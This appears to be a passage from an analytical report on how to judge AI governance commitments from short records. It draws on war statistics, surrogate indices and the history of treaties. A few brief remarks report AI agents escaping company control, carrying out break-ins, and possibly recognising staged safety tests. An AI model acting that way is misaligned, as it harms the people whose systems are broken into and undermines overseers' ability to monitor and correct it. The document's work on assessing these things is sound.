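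AI frameworks have no older equivalent with a long record from which to take a prior. A prior could instead come from the survival rates of international bodies, the safety records of other industries, or expert estimates of an average and a worst case. Each involves a judgment about which cases are comparable, and people who disagree about AI will disagree about that too. It seems best to publish the result under two or three priors, so that readers can see how much it depends on the record rather than the prior.

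Always using the worst plausible rate can make people less cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three gave an upper limit of 3 ÷ 13,000 for the test's false-alarm rate, and at that rate her chance of having the disorder was 1.8%. Winkler and colleagues estimated the false-alarm rate more realistically, using information about the test and advice from medical experts, and their estimate raised her chance to 5.3%. Using the worst-case rate would have led doctors to take the alarm less seriously. An AI company would make the same mistake if it assumed the worst about false alarms from the software monitoring its agents.

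### The dispute over the decline of war

Wars between states have the longest record examined in this way. Few have been very large since 1945, and scholars disagree about whether this "long peace" reflects a real change or a lucky run. In 2011 the psychologist Steven Pinker popularized the argument that the change is real. Clauset (2018) replied in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* that the pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it became statistically significant.

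*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) summarises the method. The data cover 95 wars between 1823 and 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The deadliest quarter, with 26,625 deaths or more, count as "large" wars.

| Period | Large wars | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| of which 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

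Clauset then asked whether an unchanging process could have produced this record. He kept the year in which each war began, gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical list, and repeated this many times. In 62% of the simulated histories, some stretch of 64 years or more had no more than five large wars. A peace like the present one is therefore quite ordinary even if the process that produces wars has not changed. To find out how long the peace would have to last to count as evidence of change, he extended the post-war pattern into the future until 95% of the simulations had more large wars than the extended record. This took about a century. If there were no large wars at all after 2003, it would take only a few decades less.

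The 62% favors the no-change view in one respect, because it counts a quiet stretch anywhere in the record. But the conclusion is similar for a stretch fixed in advance. At the average rate for the whole period, 64 years would bring five or fewer large wars about 15% of the time. Much of the contrast people notice also comes from the World Wars. Excluding 1914 to 1939, the earlier period had nine large wars in 91 years, or about one a decade, which is not very different from the rate since 1940.

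The problem is harder for wars because their sizes vary so much. If Americans' heights kept their current average but varied the way war sizes do, Clauset calculates, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people in random order could go a long time without meeting anyone tall. In his model, a war as deadly as the Second World War happens about once in 161 years, so by the rule of three, 483 years would have to pass without one to show that such wars had become rarer.

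Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reached a similar conclusion from 565 conflicts over two thousand years. Conflicts with at least 5 million casualties came 93 years apart on average, but the gaps varied enormously, so sixty years without one meant little. They found no evidence in the data for or against a change. They also found that past averages understate how deadly wars are likely to be, by about half in their main estimate, because the worst possible events have mostly not happened yet. A short record is likewise a poor guide to how often any framework meant to prevent catastrophes will fail, and an even poorer guide to how bad the failure will be.

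Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård disagreed with Clauset in *Statistical sightings of better angels* (2020). Clauset had fitted his model of war sizes to the largest wars, but they modelled the sizes of all 95 and searched for the date at which the pattern was most likely to have changed. That date was 1950, when the Korean War began. Nygård told the University of Oslo's research magazine Apollon that wars since then have killed a quarter as many people as wars before, and Cunen said that "we can already now say" the world has become more peaceful.

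The date of the change is uncertain. In an earlier University of Oslo post, Hjort looked only at the 51 deadliest wars and found the change in February 1965, during the Vietnam War. He reported that chance alone would produce so large a difference only 0.7% of the time. But he had picked the date where the difference was greatest, which makes a striking result much easier to get. His tests that did not fix a date gave weaker evidence. One found nothing significant, and another gave 6%. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) also found a change around 1950, along with others around 1910, the 1830s and 1994. If the pattern has shifted that often, it could shift again and end a peaceful period.

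Researchers also disagree about what to count. Hjort found a clear decline in battle deaths per head of world population. Clauset objects that the population has grown so much in 200 years that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline, and that there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. AI assessors also have to choose between a rate and a total. If people use AI agents ten times as much next year and break-ins triple, the rate per task falls by 70%, but the owners of computer systems have three times as many break-ins to deal with.

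The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Clauset claims only that any change was too small to show up yet, not that nothing changed, and the Oslo group's evidence mainly concerns the size of a typical war, not the chance of another world war. They differ most on the burden of proof. Clauset assumes no change until the data rule it out, whereas the Oslo group asks which description fits the data better. After three years, whether an AI framework passed or failed would depend almost entirely on which of these standards the assessor adopted.

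More information about each case might shorten the record needed. Clauset told Nautilus that a model that included where wars were fought, by whom and why could reduce the 100 to 140 years somewhat. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) tries to date the change in warfare more precisely by adding the frequency of certain words in print, but it has to assume that language and warfare changed at the same moment, which it describes as a strong assumption.

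### When the systems change faster than the record grows

All of these calculations assume that what is being tested stays the same from year to year, which is debatable for wars and plainly wrong for AI. A common measure of AI progress is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute published estimates in 2026 that this length doubles around every four months. At that rate it doubles six times in two years, a 64-fold increase, so a framework that began with models capable of an hour's work would be governing models capable of 64 hours' work. Even at the slower pace of one doubling every seven months, which fits the years from 2019 to 2025, the increase would be elevenfold.

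Nobody knows how the chance of a failure depends on task length, but the rule of three can show what is at stake. Suppose the failure rate doubles every year. A clean year in the distant past is then weak evidence, since even a rate that is alarming today would have been tiny then. Two clean years count for only about 1.1 years of experience with the present systems, and the upper bound on today's rate rises from 1.5 failures a year to 2.8. Waiting barely helps. Under this assumption the whole past, however long, never counts for more than 1.44 years:

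> 1 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 1.44, so the bound never falls below 3 ÷ 1.44 ≈ 2.1 failures a year

The rate could also fall, if developers learn from small incidents faster than their models become dangerous. If it halved every year, two clean years would count as 4.3 years, and the bound would drop to 0.7. An assessor can't tell from a clean record whether the rate is rising or falling, so they need other evidence, such as tests of each new model.

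Like models, frameworks change. An assessor who counts Anthropic's whole record since 2023 as evidence for the latest version of its policy includes years when the company worked under different rules, among them a promise to pause that no longer exists.

### What an assessor can learn sooner

When disasters are too rare to count, assessors usually turn to near misses, which happen more often and may reveal weaknesses before anyone is badly hurt. But near misses alone tighten the bound on the disaster rate less than one might expect. Suppose there were 20 near misses in two years and none became a disaster. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the share that become disasters is 3 ÷ 20, or 15%. Multiplying this by the rate of 10 near misses a year gives an upper bound of 1.5 disasters a year, the same as for two years with neither disasters nor near misses.

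Separately estimating how often a near miss would escalate can lower the bound. If engineers staged 300 break-ins and their safeguards contained every one, they could infer that at most about 1% of break-ins would get through. The bound would then fall to 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 disasters a year, or one a decade. This works only if the staged break-ins resemble real ones, which is hard to ensure when the intruder is a capable model that may recognise a test.

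Counting alone is of limited use in assessing the episodes in which OpenAI lost control of its agents. If none of 80 such episodes had caused a catastrophe, the upper limit on the chance of one per episode would still be nearly 4% by the rule of three, and higher if many of the episodes had the same cause. The causes of the episodes are probably more informative than their number. An assessor would want to know which safeguard finally stopped each one, whether it did so by design or by luck, and whether it would stop a stronger model.

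Small promises that come due often can also be tested quickly. A company that receives 300 security reports a year might promise to answer each within five days. If it did so every time, the upper bound on its rate of late answers would be 1% after one year. Such a record is good evidence of the company's competence and routine habits, but much weaker evidence that it would keep a promise that cost it billions, for the reason Downs and colleagues gave about treaties. Anthropic says it put its third level of safeguards in place as promised, and nine months later it withdrew the pledge to pause.

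A failure can count against a claimed failure rate long before a clean record could confirm it. Suppose a company claims that its framework allows less than one serious failure a century. Confirming this with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without a serious failure. But if the claim were true, the chance of a failure in the first five years would be under 5% (1 − e^(−0.05)), so one failure in that time would count against it by the same standard. This is a good reason to ask for such claims in writing, with a number, because without a number a company can describe any failure as a rare exception it expected.

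A failure refutes only the claim that failures are as rare as claimed. If a framework cut serious break-ins from ten a year to one, there would still be a failure every year, and a government that scrapped the framework after the first one would be worse off.

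## What early results predicted in older agreements

When a commitment's outcome is decades away, an assessor has to rely on proxies. Technology companies also rely on them when they test product changes. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) looks at these companies' methods and claims only that a proxy "may be informative about long-run effects". Whether it is informative depends mainly on two conditions.

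First, the commitment has to affect the outcome only through the proxy. If a rule reduces accidents only by making companies test their models more, the number of tests captures the rule's effect. But if the rule also leads companies to move risky work to a subsidiary it doesn't cover, the number of tests misses part of the effect, perhaps the more important part. Second, the relationship between the proxy and the outcome has to be the same in the new setting as in the one where it was measured.

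### A good reading and more deaths

A heart-drug trial shows what can happen when the first condition fails. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and that these can turn into a fatal rhythm. Doctors therefore had good reason to think that suppressing the extra beats with drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this in 1987.

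*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. Researchers assigned 755 patients to one of these drugs and 743 to a placebo. They stopped this part of the trial early, after an average of ten months, because patients on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on the placebo (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5). Yet *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that the drugs did suppress the extra beats. A follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early, in 1992, after more deaths.

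The drugs also made dangerous heart rhythms more likely to kill, which counting extra beats could not reveal. Anyone who had looked only at that count would have called the treatment a success. The number of reported AI incidents could mislead in a similar way if a rule punished companies for each report. Companies would report fewer incidents, and serious accidents might rise because engineers no longer learned from small ones.

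The second condition also applies to unfavorable results. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the CAST result too far, to patients with heart conditions the trial had not studied.

A proxy can also mislead when a hidden cause affects both the proxy and the outcome. For example, careful managers may be more likely to publish a safety framework and to prevent accidents. Companies with frameworks would then have fewer accidents even if publishing one prevented none, and making a careless company publish one would change little. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring such a cause can make long-term effects look larger than they are. In the worst case, the proxy improves while the outcome gets worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

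### Combining several proxies

One proxy rarely captures every way in which a policy works. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into a single prediction. Suppose an education ministry wants to know whether smaller classes will raise graduation rates, but the pupils are years away from graduating. The method has five steps:

1. Assign pupils at random to smaller or ordinary classes, and measure the effect on their maths and reading scores.
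2. Find older records of other pupils that contain the same scores and show who later graduated.
3. Use the older records to estimate how the chance of graduating depends on the two scores. This formula is the surrogate index.
4. Apply the formula to each pupil in the experiment.
5. Subtract the average prediction for ordinary classes from the average for smaller ones.

With invented numbers, suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the older records, each extra maths point goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each reading point with one 0.3 higher. The predicted effect is:

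> 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points

The assessor takes the weights from the older records rather than guessing which score matters more. Using several proxies also makes the result harder to distort. Athey and colleagues give the example of a clickbait advertisement, which gets more clicks without making anyone want the product. Measuring the time people spend on the seller's website as well would help to expose such an advertisement.

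Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian job programme for people on welfare. Researchers had assigned people to it at random in the late 1980s and followed them for nine years. In Riverside, the programme raised the average employment rate over those years by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues tried to predict that figure from Riverside's early results, using an index they built from the records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego.

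| Quarters of Riverside data used | Average effect so far | Effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

Someone who assumed after a year and a half that the early effect would last would have predicted almost twice the true figure. Riverside pushed people to take any job quickly, and their advantage over the control group later shrank. The index came within 0.3 points of the true figure because the older records showed how much early employment was worth over nine years.

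Six quarters of data were enough to predict the nine-year outcome, but an assessor in 1990 could not have known that. The index was far too low with one quarter of data, and researchers could tell which prediction to trust only because they had the nine-year outcome. The second condition also didn't hold exactly. Among people with similar backgrounds and the same record over the first six quarters, long-term employment was about 1.1 percentage points lower in Riverside than in the other three places, more than chance would easily explain.

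The prediction also depends heavily on its assumptions. Without assuming that the programme worked entirely through the proxies, Athey and colleagues could say only that its effect lay between −18.6 and +12.4 points. Without assuming that the link was the same in Riverside as elsewhere, they got a range of −7.6 to +19.4 points. Both ranges include zero, so neither shows whether the programme helped.

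Companies that run many similar experiments can check such assumptions repeatedly. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that, after the first month, predictions from an index were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) used two weeks of data from Netflix experiments to predict which changes would look beneficial after two months. Of the changes the index favoured, 79% looked beneficial at two months, and the index identified 65% of all the changes that looked beneficial then. About one in five of its recommendations was therefore wrong, even though many past tests were available and the predictions covered only two months.

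There is no set of AI governance frameworks with both early measurements and results from decades later. The nearest substitute is the history of other international agreements.

### Three agreements after three years

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and aerosols. It took effect in January 1989. Industrial countries had to freeze CFC use at the 1986 level, then halve it by the end of the 1990s. By January 1992, an assessor would have found CFC use falling faster than required and rated the freeze "met".

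The ozone layer kept getting worse because CFCs stay in the air for decades, and the hole over Antarctica grew through the 1990s. An assessor who judged the Montreal Protocol by that outcome would have concluded that it was failing. CFC production was a better guide because chemists already knew how CFCs destroy ozone, and that chemistry doesn't depend on who makes them.

Even so, halving CFC use, as the original terms required, would not have saved the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC use, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. The worldwide ban on production for most uses followed in 2010. An early verdict of "met" was therefore a good sign partly because governments replaced the original promise with a much harder one.

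In 2018, scientists measuring the air at remote stations reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. An assessor who relied on governments' reports would have missed the violation. Later research traced a large part of the rise to eastern China, and emissions fell again after 2018. A UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022 still expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

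The Kyoto Protocol had almost the opposite result, with excellent compliance but a disappointing outcome. Industrial countries agreed in 1997 to limit their average greenhouse-gas emissions in 2008–2012. The treaty took effect in February 2005, and three years later its first period had barely begun, so an assessor would have rated the commitments "not yet due". But the countries' combined emissions were already well below their 1990 level, so the assessor could have predicted that they would comply.

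That prediction would have been right. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, found that of the 36 countries that took part fully, only nine emitted more than they had promised. Those nine exceeded their limits only slightly and made up the difference with credits or spare allowances, as the treaty permitted. Every country that had a target and stayed in the treaty complied.

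The countries had promised to cut their combined emissions by 4% from 1990 and recorded a cut of 24%, according to Morel and Shishlov (2014). Most of the excess was "hot air", spare allowances that former communist countries had because their industries collapsed after 1990. Shishlov and colleagues put the overachievement at 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, of which hot air made up 2.2 billion. They also estimate that full participation by the United States and Canada would have reduced it by a net 1 billion. Neither factor alone would have caused the group to miss its target. If the two effects simply add up, the group would have missed it by 0.8 billion tonnes a year:

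> 2.4 − 2.2 − 1.0 = −0.8

World carbon dioxide emissions were almost 40% higher in 2009 than in 1990. Much of the growth came from developing countries, which had no targets and by then produced more than half of the total. The signatories' emissions were therefore a poor proxy for the world's. Still, world emissions might have risen further without Kyoto. Shishlov and colleagues did not measure the effect of national climate policies, or how much industry moved to countries without limits.

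The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It took effect in August 1923. Three years later, the navies had scrapped or cancelled dozens of large ships and built hardly any new ones, so an assessor would have rated the main promise "met". The one warning sign was that the navies had begun to compete in building cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number.

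The battleship limits held for about 13 years. Japan's government had come to regard its lower limit as unacceptable, so it gave notice at the end of 1934, and the treaty lapsed two years later. Japan had the right to leave, so its exit should be classed as "withdrawn or rewritten". The early verdict was accurate about the 1920s but almost useless for predicting what would happen by 1937.

### Features that went with lasting success

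Some differences between the three treaties were visible early on.

| Feature | Montreal | Kyoto | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | National reports, plus scientists' measurements of the air | National emissions accounts, which outside experts reviewed | No inspections |
| Tightening the limits | A two-thirds vote can bind every party without new ratification | Each new period needed an amendment that countries had to ratify | A new conference and a new treaty |
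| Help with costs | A fund for developing countries, agreed in 1990 | Credits for projects in developing countries | None |
| Pressure on outsiders | Restrictions on trade in CFCs | None | None |

The revision rule seems especially important because the first version of a treaty is often too weak. Montreal's parties tightened their limits within three years. Kyoto's parties agreed on targets for a second period, 2013–2020, but the amendment took effect on the last day of 2020. Montreal's fund also mattered, because developing countries had little reason to give up cheap chemicals at their own expense. Kyoto's monitoring was also good, so monitoring alone doesn't explain why the two treaties had different results.

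The Montreal Protocol also addressed an easier problem. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, substitutes were feasible, and the largest American producer came to support controls. Governments may have accepted strict rules because compliance would be cheap, in which case the rules would explain less of the protocol's success. Downs and colleagues made this argument about treaties in general.

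Three cases chosen because they are famous can't establish a rule. Montreal is the only one of the three with trade restrictions, but it is also the only one about ozone-depleting chemicals, and we can't tell from the comparison which of these differences matters. Counterexamples are also easy to find, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which has lasted for more than fifty years without inspectors. These features are more useful as questions to ask about a new AI agreement than as items to add up into a score.

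### How often international organisations end

A larger set of cases gives an assessor a base rate that doesn't depend on which treaties come to mind. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39%, had ended. But 101 of these merged with another body or passed their work to a successor, so only about one in five of the 561 closed, expired or faded away without a merger or successor.

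By these figures, surviving three years is only weak evidence that an organisation will last. Of the 218 organisations that ended, 47 did so within ten years of their founding. If those endings were spread evenly over the decade, about 14 came in the first three years. The other 204, or 94%, would have passed a check three years after their founding. An assessor who initially put the chance of a new organisation ending within the period studied at 39% could lower that estimate only to 37% (204 ÷ 547) after it survived three years.

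A calm period is also a poor guide to what follows. The share of existing international organisations that ended was 29% in the 1940s, 5% in the 1980s and 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War. *What Kills International Organizations?* identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of such endings. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that technical and scientific bodies, global organisations and those with many members were less likely to end than others. Security organisations were more likely to end, at least when a body with a successor counts as a survivor. A forum for standards on testing models may therefore be more likely to last than one for limiting military AI.

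The base rate probably overstates the survival prospects of most AI commitments. The data include only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. The White House commitments and the Seoul commitments have none of these. Survival is also weak evidence of usefulness, since some organisations continue in name while doing almost nothing.

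### Leaving a treaty

A framework can continue after its most important members leave. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no recent increase. By some calculations, about 90% of threats to withdraw were not carried out. About half of the countries that left later returned. The United States has left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, twice, and its third withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026.

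An assessor should record threats to leave, formal notices of withdrawal and actual departures separately. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* found that individual withdrawals generally made no difference to whether organisations survived, but that organisations were more likely to end as a larger share of their members left.

The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which took effect in 1999, has lost five of its 166 parties, or 3%. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that Finland and Poland had given notice to leave early in 2026. All five border Russia and cited its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The risk of leaving was therefore much higher than 3% among the countries with most reason to fear an invasion, although Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed.

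*Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2025) lists when the five countries joined the landmine treaty, from Lithuania in 2003 to Finland and Poland in 2012. Each had belonged for at least 13 years before withdrawing, and a three-year review would have found nothing wrong. A country can easily give up landmines while it expects peace. Years of compliance in easy conditions were therefore weak evidence of what the countries would do in hard ones, as was also true of Anthropic's pledge to pause.

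Lithuania's withdrawal from the convention on cluster munitions was a more informative early sign. ReliefWeb calls the withdrawal unprecedented, and it took effect in March 2025, nine months before Lithuania left the landmine treaty. The five governments that left the landmine treaty used its exit clause and gave the required six months' notice, so they withdrew their promises without breaking them. Ukraine instead tried to suspend the treaty during the war. The other parties rejected this because the treaty has no provision for suspension, so any Ukrainian use of the mines it bans would still be a breach.

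### Which AI measures predict anything

The first large set of commitments on frontier AI dates from 2023, so no one can yet show that early measures of how well companies keep them predict outcomes ten years later. There is evidence for some links between early measures and later outcomes over shorter periods or in other fields.

| Early measure | Later result it stands for | Evidence for the link |
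|---|---|---|
| A G7 member's full marks at six months | Full marks after a year | Demonstrated: 91 of 92 lasted, though both scores count outputs |
| Selling a whole business as a condition of a merger | Continued competition | Demonstrated by the FTC in other industries, not in AI |
| Computing power used in training | What a model can do | Partly demonstrated, but the link shifts as methods improve |
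| Labels on AI-made media | Fewer people deceived | Mixed evidence on how people react to labels |
| A published safety framework or a high safety grade | Fewer serious accidents | Assumed |
| Signatures on a declaration about military AI | More lawful use of weapons | Assumed |

Assessors have so far only assumed the links that matter most for safety, and the public record is not reassuring about them. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest scores in the last three editions of the AI Safety Index, yet their models were responsible for the best-known break-ins of 2026. This could mean that the grades don't measure what prevents break-ins. These companies may also run more capable agents than lower-scoring companies do, or have searched their records more thoroughly.

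Assessors could begin to separate these explanations without waiting decades by comparing each company's grades from summer 2026 with its number of confirmed break-ins per million hours of agent activity over the following year. An outside auditor would have to search every company's logs in the same way. The result would be rough with only nine companies, and it would cover only one kind of failure, but assessors would be measuring a relationship between grades and break-ins that they now assume.
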